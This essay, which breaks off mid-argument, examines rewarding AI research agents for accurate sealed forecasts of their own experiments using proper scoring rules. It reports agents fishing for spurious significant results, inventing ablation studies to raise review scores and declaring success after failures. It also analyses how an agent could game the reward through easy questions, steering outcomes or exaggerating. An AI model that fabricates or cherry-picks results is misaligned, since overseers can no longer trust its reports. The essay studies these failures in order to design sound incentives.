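# Rewarding AI research agents for accurate forecasts of their own experiments

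## What is being proposed, and the problem it answers

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, reads earlier papers, proposes experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results, all with little human help. Developers train these agents partly by reward, which means that each piece of work gets a score and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Someone therefore has to decide how to score a piece of research.

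One proposal is to reward AI research agents for accurately forecasting the results of their own experiments. Before an experiment runs, the agent states how probable a particular result is. The closer that probability is to what happens, the larger the reward, so correctly predicting a failure is rewarded as much as correctly predicting a success. Much of the proposal's appeal is that the more obvious scheme, rewarding positive or impressive results, is likely to go badly.

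### Paying for positive results

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a positive finding and 0 for anything else. If whoever hands out the reward can't tell the difference, the agent gets 1 for a real discovery, a fluke picked out of twenty attempts, or a number it made up. Real discoveries are the hardest of these to produce. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system that tries to improve on a published paper, reports that about ten ideas were generated per paper to get one that worked. At that rate, an honest agent would get 0 about nine times in ten.

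An AI agent can present a fluke as a finding without lying. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked AI agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the subgroup and the regression. A test fixed in advance would be statistically significant on about one in twenty such datasets. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect on 97 of the 99 datasets where its code ran. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

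When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data from the same simulation, the results were significant only 4 to 6% of the time, about the 5% expected by chance. Each analysis was sound on its own, and the error came from how Luna chose among them. With eighteen independent measurements, the probability that at least one seems significant by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%, even before the agent tries different subgroups or control variables.

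Jr. AI Scientist describes a system whose writing agent fabricated experiments. The agent drafted a paper, then revised it in response to comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes), the agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The reviewer saw only the text, so it could not detect the fabrication. Instructing the agent not to invent data did not stop this. Giving it complete and well-organised results helped more, but even the finished papers described side experiments that nobody had run.

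Neither case involved training on the bad incentive. The agents in the first case were responding to a request, and the agent in the second was responding to a reviewer. Still, training on that review score would almost certainly have reinforced the fabrications. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four autonomous research attempts in which models announced success after clear failures. It attributes this habit to training that already rewards models for being agreeable, which is a reasonable guess.

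The evidence on how today's agents behave is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026), most of the people asked had expected cherry-picking, but the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research* (2026), two agents were told to pick, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one of the agents changed its stated verdict anyway. So agents don't always cheat, and the objection to rewarding positive results is mainly about what agents would become after many rounds of training.

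### One round of the procedure

Collections of text for training language models contain many duplicate documents. Say an agent suspects that removing the duplicates would make the trained model better. A round of the proposed scheme then goes like this:

1. The proposer defines a *registered event*, a yes-or-no statement about the result, before anything runs. Here it is: "removing duplicate training documents raises benchmark accuracy by at least 1 point".
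2. The forecaster gives the event a probability p, here 0.7, and enters it in a record that nobody can alter afterwards. This is the *sealed forecast*.
3. The executor runs the experiment: it trains one model on the full text and another on the text without duplicates, and tests both.
4. The judge of the outcome decides whether the event occurred, and sets x to 1 if it did and to 0 if it did not.
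5. The agent receives 1 − (p − x)² as its reward. The squared gap (p − x)² is the *Brier loss*.

If accuracy rises by a point or more, the agent gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If it doesn't, the agent gets 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. A more sceptical agent that had sealed a forecast of 0.3 would get 0.51 if accuracy rose by that much and 0.91 if it didn't.

| How the agent earns its reward | Accuracy rises by at least 1 point | It does not |
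|---|---|---|
| Pay for positive results | 1 | 0 |
| Pay for the forecast, after sealing 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Pay for the forecast, after sealing 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Exaggerating lowers the agent's expected reward. If it believes the probability is 0.7 but seals a forecast of 0.9, it can expect 0.75 on average instead of 0.79. The table also shows that once the agent has sealed 0.7, its reward is 0.40 higher if accuracy rises than if it doesn't. This difference is the agent's *stake in the outcome*. The scheme makes it smaller than rewarding positive results would, but doesn't remove it.

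One agent may hold several of the four roles (proposer, forecaster, executor and judge of the outcome). If it holds all four and nobody checks, the scheme fails, because the agent can seal a probability of 1, report that the event occurred and collect the full reward without running the experiment.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, carried out nearly the whole procedure with six models and seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed 415 small experiments, and for each one the proposing model registered an event and the probability that it would occur. A separate executor, which saw neither the forecasts nor the name of the proposing model, then attempted every experiment. In 58 of the 412 experiments that yielded a result, the executor was another copy of the proposing model. Kanke deleted the results that the executor submitted and reran its evaluation code on a new machine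 to determine whether the event had occurred. Three models then audited whether each experiment was valid and matched what the proposer had registered. Two of the three, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had also served as proposers and executors. Kanke scored the forecasts to compare the models and did not train any model on the scores.

The reward depends on how the forecast event is worded, so it may not reflect whether the hypothesis is good. On one paper, four of Kanke's agents and teams tested the same hypothesis, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of equal size. Three reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the proposers had set the threshold at a gap of 5 percentage points, and their results met it. The fourth had set it at 8 points, and its result fell short.

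### Where the idea comes from

The Dutch psychologist Wim Hofstee wanted researchers to bet on their results. *Scoring Rules for Competing Predictions* (Hofstee and Nevels, 1980) describes a version in which two people give different probabilities for the same event and one pays the other according to a formula. In its election example, one person gives a candidate a probability of 0.7 and the other gives 0.9. If the candidate wins, the more confident person collects 0.08 from the other, and if the candidate loses, the more confident person pays 0.32. These amounts are the differences between the two people's Brier losses. A 1977 version of the bet split the stakes in proportion to the probability each side gave to what happened. Hofstee and Nevels proved that this split gave people a reason to misstate their beliefs, which the quadratic formula from 1980 does not.

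Their motive was close to that of the present proposal. They saw scientists as seeking reputation, and wanted rules that would give them no reason to publish selectively. They also saw that scoring a lone forecaster doesn't account for how hard the predictions are, so a rational investigator would look for questions where success is nearly certain. In a bet, the opponent's forecast serves as the baseline, so a forecaster who agrees with everybody earns nothing. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Wim Hofstee (1936-2021) and the Theory of Psychological Relativity* describes the fuller model of 1984, in which a study takes place only if two scientists disagree. The two design it together, then exchange "units of reputation" according to the result.

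Hofstee did not want anyone to implement the betting model literally. In *Do not take the betting model literally*, a reply to a critic, Hofstee and Nevels (1981) conceded that honesty is the best strategy only for someone who values each unit of winnings equally, which people don't do with money. They added that the parties must set the stakes in advance, and that an opponent who deliberately takes the middle position undermines the other side's incentive to be honest. An AI agent trained to maximise its average reward probably fits the assumption about winnings better than a person betting money does. The other two difficulties apply to any scheme that pits forecasters against each other.

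The economist Robin Hanson came to betting from a complaint about academic careers. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that academics earn their rewards mainly by telling a good story, and too little by being right. The remedy was a market in "idea futures". A trader buys a coupon that pays $10 if some claim proves true, and if the coupon sells for $3.20, the market as a whole is giving the claim a 32% chance. Backing a claim that everyone already accepts earns little, while backing an unpopular one that proves right earns a lot. (Researchers have since run small markets on whether published findings will replicate.)

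In one of Hanson's invented scenarios, a laboratory measures the mass of a particle, keeps the result secret, buys bets at the old price and only then publishes. It profits from knowing the answer before others do. The scheme for research agents instead requires the agent to seal its forecast before it runs the experiment, and rewards it for the forecast's accuracy.

The third precursor is preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines it as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. Medical trials adopted it first. Psychology followed after a large replication project in 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration limits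 the selective reporting of chance results.

Vaccaro thinks AI experiments need it even more, since another run takes seconds and costs pennies. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly reversed.

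A registered event is a small preregistration and rules out some of the same choices. But preregistration doesn't change the motive to get a positive result, because researchers in most careers still do better when a study comes out positive. Forecast scoring adds a probability to the plan and bases the reward on how accurate that probability is.

### The argument in premises

The case for the reward can be set out as follows.

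1. An agent earns most, on average, by stating the probability that it actually believes.
2. The reward favours no result as such, so a null result can pay as well as a positive one.
3. Experimental results are partly foreseeable.
4. An agent cannot raise its score by choosing easy questions.
5. An agent cannot raise its score by steering the outcome.
6. An agent cannot raise its score through people who read the forecast and act on it.

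*Conclusion:* training on this reward teaches the agent to understand what it studies.

If an agent can't increase its reward by lying, fishing for positive results, dodging hard questions or interfering, it can do so only by learning more about how experiments turn out. "Understand" must be read in a weak sense here, since an agent might learn that removing duplicates usually helps without knowing why.

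Rewarding forecasts can teach an agent to predict individual experiments only if their results are partly foreseeable. If the results were pure surprises, the best any agent could do would be to learn how often events of a given kind occur and forecast that frequency every time. An agent that knows nothing can score 0.75 on every forecast, whatever happens, by sealing a probability of 0.5.

Easy questions seem to be the most immediate threat, a problem Hofstee and Nevels had already identified in 1980. Suppose our agent registers the event "accuracy rises by at least 50 points" and seals a probability of 0.01. It will almost certainly earn 0.9999, but nobody will learn anything about duplicates.

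The standard theory of scoring rules mostly sets interference aside by assuming that the forecaster has no influence on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. The assumption holds for a weather forecaster but not for a research agent that runs its own experiments. After sealing a forecast of 0.7, the agent could try one definition of "duplicate" after another until the gain reaches a full point. This is the old search for flukes, with the forecast score as a new motive. If it had sealed 0.05 instead, it could leave in a bug that keeps the gain small.

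The agent's forecast may also affect the result without the agent touching the experiment. If the people who allocate computing time see that the agent forecasts a probability of 0.1 for a gain of 1 point, they may give the project a smaller model and a shorter run, which makes that gain less likely.

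## Proper scoring rules and calibration

The case for rewarding agents for their forecasts depends on an agent receiving the highest reward, on average, when it states the probability it believes. This is a theorem, and its proof for the Brier loss takes two lines.

### Why honesty earns most

Let q be the probability that the agent really gives the registered event, and p the probability it seals. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, whatever q is, the agent's expected score is higher at p = q than at any other p. With the Brier loss, the agent expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

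expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's report p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. The agent therefore gets its best average score only by reporting what it believes, and misreporting lowers that average by (p − q)². An agent that believes 0.7 and seals 0.9 loses an average of 0.2² = 0.04 per experiment, which is the drop from 0.79 to 0.75 in the duplicates example.

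A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose the agent gets 1 if the outcome it called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. An agent that believes an outcome has a 0.7 probability can't expect a higher score than it gets by reporting 0.7, but it does equally well by reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Its forecasts would therefore reveal only which outcome it thinks is more likely.

Other natural-looking rules are worse. One gives the agent a score of p, its reported probability, if the event occurs and 1 − p if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 can then expect 0.58 from reporting it honestly but 0.70 from reporting 1. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) test a similar rule, the linear score, on real weather forecasts. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each built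 from five runs of a weather model, and looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread of the five runs to get the best average score. The typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread, so the factor should exceed 1. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the linear score, which amounts to claiming a precision of about a tenth of a millibar when typical errors were over three millibars.

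### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The Brier loss is one of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules. For any of them, plotting the expected reward of a fixed report p against the true belief q gives a straight line, because the expected reward is q times the reward if the event happens plus (1 − q) times the reward if it doesn't. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, the line for p = 0.7 runs from 0.51 at q = 0 to 0.91 at q = 1.

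Every possible report has its own line. If the rule is proper, an honest agent is always on the highest line at its q, so its expected reward traces the upper edge of the whole family of lines. Such an edge is always convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl. For the Brier reward the edge is

G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q),

which is 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. The line for p = 0.7 touches this curve at q = 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else.

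The construction also works in reverse. Take any strictly convex curve G, draw the tangent at p, and pay the agent the height of that tangent at q = 1 if the event occurs and at q = 0 if it doesn't:

reward if the event occurs = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

reward if it does not = G(p) − pG′(p)

The resulting rule is strictly proper because a tangent to a strictly convex curve touches it at only one point. With the G above, the two lines give back 1 − (1 − p)² and 1 − p². According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made proper rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave the fully general characterisation.

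Convexity also means that knowledge pays. Say an agent gives an experiment a 0.4 chance, and some further reading would move it to either 0.7 or 0.1, with equal probability. Without the reading it can expect 0.76. With it, the agent can expect the average of 0.79 and 0.91, which is 0.85. (The same shape is why near-certain questions pay best.)

### Brier loss or log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the actual outcome. Like the Brier loss, it is strictly proper, and it differs mainly in how it penalizes confident errors.

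| Probability given to what happened | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | minus infinity |

On a yes-or-no question, the Brier loss never exceeds 1, so an agent that gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.1 can lose at most 0.19 more by lowering it. The log score has no lower limit, so a single forecast of zero for something that then happens outweighs any number of good forecasts. A developer can limit the penalty by forbidding forecasts below 0.01 or above 0.99, but then won't learn how unlikely the agent thinks rarer events are.

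The log score therefore gives more weight than the Brier score to errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. Reporting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 raises the agent's expected Brier loss by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the increase from reporting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7. Under the log score, the first error raises expected loss by 0.014, about two thirds as much as the second.

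Each scoring rule corresponds to an assumption about the costs of the decisions a forecast will inform. Suppose a lab can pay c for a follow-up project that returns x, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the lab goes ahead whenever the forecast p is above c. If c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the lab's average gain from following the forecast is xp − p²/2, which is half of x − (p − x)². The Brier loss is therefore proportional to what the lab loses on average by relying on this forecast instead of a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Mark Schervish, show that the log score instead weights each cost c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1.

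A research agent's typical forecast is probably near the middle of the probability range, because the agent doesn't know the answer yet. Records of experiments also contain mistakes. Both facts favour the bounded rule over the log score. The case for the log score is stronger when the rare result is the important one, as in a test for a dangerous failure. The log score is also the familiar choice in machine learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, points out that its negative is the loss developers use to train large language models.

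### When the result is a number

A yes-or-no event doesn't record the size of a change. If removing duplicates raises accuracy by 0.9 points, the event "accuracy rises by at least 1 point" does not occur, just as it would not if accuracy had collapsed. The choice of threshold can also determine whose forecast counts as right, as it did in Kanke's study.

Alternatively, the agent can give a range that it estimates has an 80% chance of containing the gain, with a 10% chance of the gain falling on each side. Its penalty under the *interval score* is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the gain falls outside it. (The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, here 0.2.) If the agent gives a range of −0.5 to 2.5 points, the penalty is 3 for a gain of 1.2 and 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8 for a gain of 3.0.

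The agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its honest beliefs. If it raises the upper end slightly, the penalty for width grows by the same amount, and the penalty for missing shrinks by ten times that amount if the result lies above the interval. In expectation, these two effects balance exactly when the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a result above the upper end.

Judging intervals first by how often they contain the result and then by how narrow they are can favor intervals that don't reflect the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods. All three produced intervals that contained the result about 95% of the time, as intended. The method with the narrowest intervals, which averaged 3.79 in width, shrank the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. The intervals based on the true probabilities averaged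 4.00 but had the best interval score, with a mean penalty of 9.55 compared with 10.64 for the narrowest intervals.

The agent can also forecast a whole distribution by stating, for every number y, the probability that the gain will be at most y. Each y defines a yes-or-no event with its own Brier loss, and the *continuous ranked probability score* adds up these losses over all y, so nobody has to choose a threshold. The score has the same units as the result, and if the agent names a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

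Suppose the agent forecasts a normal distribution for the gain, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1. Its loss is 0.23 if the gain is 1 and 1.45 if the gain is 3. If it had forecast only the number 1, its loss would have been 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the distribution matches what the agent believes, its expected loss is 0.56 when it reports the distribution and 0.80 when it reports only the number 1.

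The log score also works for distributions, but it depends only on the density at the observed value and gives no credit for probability placed nearby. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that this is the right way to judge a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. For experiments, the atmospheric scientists seem right to me, because if the measured gain is 1.2 points, an agent that expected 1.1 understood more than one that expected 5.

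### What the proof takes for granted

The two-line proof holds only if, among other conditions, the agent's report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do influence outcomes, every strictly proper rule has cases in which the honest report does not maximize the agent's expected score.

The agent must also care only about its expected score. A cautious person might forecast 0.5 on everything because it guarantees a score of 0.75. Economists avoid this problem by paying in lottery tickets. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the forecaster wins a fixed prize if the loss is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. A lower loss raises the chance of winning the larger prize, which everybody wants regardless of their attitude to risk.

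Proper scoring rules are less effective at getting honest forecasts from people than theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that when they explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the probability range, and people were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. An AI agent trained to maximise its average reward should not have this bias, unless the training method transforms the rewards, for example by ranking attempts against each other.

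Finally, the judge must record outcomes accurately, because the agent learns to forecast what the judge records. Both fraud and honest mistakes therefore distort its forecasts. If the judge gets one outcome in ten wrong at random, an agent that gives an event a 0.9 chance gets its best expected score by reporting 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

### Calibration and discrimination

An honest agent may still know very little. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments and 40 give positive results. An agent that seals a forecast of 40% for each one is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of them were positive. But nobody can use its forecasts to tell which experiments will succeed.

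The Brier loss separates these two qualities. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

average Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the terms starts with grouping the experiments by the agent's stated probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of positive results in the group, so zero means perfect calibration. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and measures discrimination. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and is the same for every forecaster.

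Two more agents can sort the experiments into a promising half, where 35 of 50 succeed, and an unpromising half, where 5 of 50 do. One forecasts the correct frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1. The other is too optimistic and forecasts 0.9 and 0.3.

| What the agent says | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
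| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The optimist is the only one of the three agents with bad calibration, yet it is far more useful than the agent that always says 0.4. A lab that could run only 50 of the experiments would get 35 positive results by following the optimist's forecasts, and about 20 by choosing at random.

The optimist's forecasts are also easy to correct by reading 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.3 as 0.1. Zhu and Ebert point out that, in general, statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) discuss a simple procedure that makes such corrections as results come in. It replaces each forecast with the share of past occasions with that same forecast on which the event happened. In the long run, this removes the loss from bad calibration and keeps the forecaster's expertise.

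A similar split into calibration and what remains holds for every proper rule, as Foster and Hart show, but different rules can rank forecasters' discrimination differently. Suppose half of a set of experiments succeed. One forecaster divides them into two equal groups and correctly gives a success probability of 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. A second forecaster knows the outcome of 30 in every 100 experiments and says 0.5 for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has the lower Brier loss, 0.16 against 0.175, but the second has the better log score, −0.485 against −0.500. The choice of rule therefore partly determines which kind of knowledge earns more reward.

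If an agent never states the same probability twice, each group in the split holds a single experiment, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the reliability term is meaningless. Analysts usually pool nearby forecasts to avoid this, but Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the loss.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Good calibration need not be evidence of knowledge. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can, by randomising its forecasts, become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes.

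Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who picks outcomes to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any probabilities it used to randomise, the forecaster could repeat those probabilities, rounded to a fixed grid, and be calibrated up to the rounding. The minimax theorem for games of this kind implies that the forecaster can do as well without the announcement if it can randomise. Without randomising it would fail, because Nature could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise.

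The survey also describes a broader result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives a result after finitely many forecasts and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it too. This problem partly applies to proper scores. They can show which of two forecasters did better on the same events, but an average reward of 0.85 doesn't by itself show that an agent knows anything, since the experiments may have been easy to predict.

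Rewarding an agent for calibration would also reward dishonest forecasts. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to experiments. Suppose an agent faces 100 experiments that are coin flips, then 100 that it knows will fail, then 100 that it knows will succeed. It honestly forecasts 0.5 for each coin flip, and 56 of them succeed. If it forecasts the rest honestly, it ends with a small calibration error. If it instead forecasts 0.5 for 12 of the certain failures, 56 of its 112 forecasts of 0.5 succeed and its error is zero. The Brier loss would penalize each of those 12 dishonest forecasts by 0.25.

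An even simpler trick is to give the same forecast every time. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that, on the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never worsens a forecaster's score, whatever the outcomes, and often improves it. They then construct a measure that rewards honesty when the forecaster submits all its forecasts at once. Gokul and colleagues prove that when forecasts are made one after another, no measure that reliably distinguishes calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make honesty exactly optimal, although the gain from lying can be made tiny.

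The reward should be a proper score rather than a calibration measure, even a perfectly truthful one. An agent that always forecasts a 0.4 chance of success is calibrated if 40% of its experiments succeed, so any calibration measure must give it an error close to zero. Yet its forecasts don't distinguish the experiments that will succeed from those that will fail. Calibration is still useful for diagnosing what is wrong with a forecaster.

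### How weak the incentive is

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast has the best expected score, but the margin can be small. If the true probability is 0.7 and an agent seals a forecast of 0.6, its score is worse than an honest forecast's by an average of 0.1² = 0.01 per experiment. In any single experiment, the lower forecast worsens the score by 0.07 if the event occurs and improves it by 0.13 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.092.

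The average loss is two standard errors from zero when 0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√n, where n is the number of experiments. This gives an n of about 336, so all 412 experiments that yielded a result in Kanke's study would only just be enough. In general, n = 16q(1 − q)/d², where d is the size of the misreport, so detecting a misreport of 0.2 takes 84 experiments and detecting one of 0.05 takes 1,344.

These figures assume that both forecasts concern the same experiments. If one agent seals a forecast of 0.7 and another seals 0.6 on separate experiments, luck in the outcomes no longer cancels, and each agent needs about 1,680 experiments. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't help, because the noise grows by the same factor. Switching to the log score doesn't help either, since it requires about 350 shared experiments, compared with 336 for the Brier loss.

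Small forecast errors matter little to a lab for the same reason that they barely lower the agent's score. The score's flatness near the honest forecast becomes a problem when the agent has another incentive to shift its report. Suppose reviewers prefer confident proposals, which adds 0.1 × p to the agent's reward for reporting probability p. If the agent believes the probability is q, its best report is then q + 0.05, and doubling the bonus doubles the shift. Training can still pick up a weak signal by averaging over many forecasts, but each forecast needs an experiment to settle it, which takes computing time.

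### Prizes for the best forecaster

If a developer rewards only the agent with the best score, perhaps to sharpen the incentive, honesty is no longer guaranteed to be an agent's best strategy. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), give the example of two forecasters who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't occur, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reports something above 0.9 while the other stays honest, it wins if the event occurs, which it thinks has an 80% chance. Lichtendahl and Winkler, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), found that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

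Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He modelled both the games and what the other entrants would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration is less likely to win when each contest includes more experiments. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.7, and an honest agent competes with one that always forecasts 1. The exaggerator wins 70% of the time over a single experiment. It wins about 15% of the time over 10 experiments and almost never over 100. Having many competitors has the opposite effect, because at least one exaggerator is likely to beat the honest agents.

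The straightforward remedy is to reward each agent with its own score. Subtracting the average score of its rivals is also safe, because the agent's report can't affect that average. Dividing by the total of everyone's scores is unsafe because the agent's own report affects the total. When there can be only one winner, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing one makes honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning, but it often picks the wrong forecaster when there is only one event. For many independent events, they hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The probability that this selects the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

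A developer can create this kind of contest without offering a prize. If they run twenty versions of an agent on a few experiments and keep the one with the best forecast score, they favour versions that exaggerated their forecasts and got lucky.

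## Whether the reward depends on which result occurs

The proposal assumes that the reward favours no result as such. This is true only in the sense that, before the run, an honest agent that predicts failure can expect as much reward as one that is equally confident of success. The expected reward still varies between experiments, and once an agent has sealed its forecast, it almost always earns more from one result than from the other.

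### Before the run

An agent that honestly reports a probability p expects a reward of 1 − p(1 − p), which is the same for p and 1 − p. An agent that is 80% sure that removing duplicates will raise accuracy by a point expects 0.84, and so does an agent that is 80% sure it won't. If the lab instead gave a reward of 1 for a positive result and 0 otherwise, the two agents would expect 0.8 and 0.2.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent registers a statement or its opposite. If the agent registers "accuracy rises by at least 1 point" and seals a probability of 0.2, it gets the same reward for any given result as if it had registered the opposite statement and sealed 0.8.

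This equality holds because the Brier loss is symmetric, as is the log score, but some strictly proper rules are not. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe a family that includes many asymmetric rules. One member, after rescaling, has these losses:

loss if the event occurs = (1 − p)³

loss if it does not = 1.5p² − p³

An agent still maximizes its expected reward here by reporting its true probabilities. But the loss is 1 for ruling out an event that occurs and only 0.5 for being certain of an event that doesn't. If the reward is 1 minus the loss, an honest agent expects a reward of 0.856 from an event it gives a 0.2 chance and 0.904 from one it gives a 0.8 chance. It would therefore prefer hypotheses it expects to succeed, or reword the doubtful ones as predictions of failure.

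A developer might still want an asymmetric rule if overlooking one result is worse than overlooking the other. Merkle and Steyvers used forecasts of world events. A "yes" always meant a change, such as a new conflict, and usually mattered more than a "no". Among ten people who had answered the same 21 questions, the person who came first under one asymmetric rule came sixth under the Brier loss.

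A symmetric rule is neutral between the event occurring and not occurring, but this is not the same as being neutral between a positive and a null finding. Kanke had three AI reviewers read the evidence from each experiment. They judged the evidence informative in 50% of the valid experiments whose registered event did not occur, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in 20% of those whose event did occur. The forecast reward does not depend on how informative the evidence is, so an agent can receive as much reward for an inconclusive experiment as for a decisive one.

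The expected reward is lowest at p = 0.5, so an agent that chooses its own experiments has a reason to choose predictable ones.

### After the forecast is sealed

Once the agent has sealed p, only the result can change its reward. Its stake in the outcome is the reward if the event occurs minus the reward if it doesn't:

Brier stake = [1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − p²] = 2p − 1

log stake = ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

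| Sealed forecast | Expected reward if honest | Reward if the event occurs | Reward if it does not | Brier stake | Log stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.96 | −0.60 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 2.20 |

(The three reward columns use the Brier loss.)

The agent's reward is the same for either result only if it sealed a forecast of 0.5. If it sealed a 0.2 chance of success, its Brier reward is 0.60 higher when the experiment fails, even if the hypothesis was its own. This difference in reward between the two results can never exceed 1 under the Brier score, but under the log score it has no limit and reaches 4.6 at a forecast of 0.99. The two scores use different units, so the sizes of these differences aren't directly comparable.

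Negative stakes would probably be common. The registered events in Kanke's study occurred 37% of the time. Because the Brier stake is linear in p, forecasts that averaged 0.37 would give an average stake of −0.26. The rate varied from 20% for events proposed by GPT-6 Astra to 55% for those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1, which would mean average stakes of −0.60 and 0.10 if the forecasts matched those rates. Astra's events occurred less often partly because it usually required a bound of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to pass the threshold. So an agent that sets demanding tests for its hypotheses and forecasts the results honestly will usually get a higher reward when the hypotheses fail than when they pass.

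### Why no proper rule removes the stake

It would be convenient to have a rule that rewards honesty and leaves the agent indifferent afterwards. No such rule exists. Suppose the agent believes the probability is q and seals p. Then

expected reward = (reward for p if the event does not occur) + q × (stake at p).

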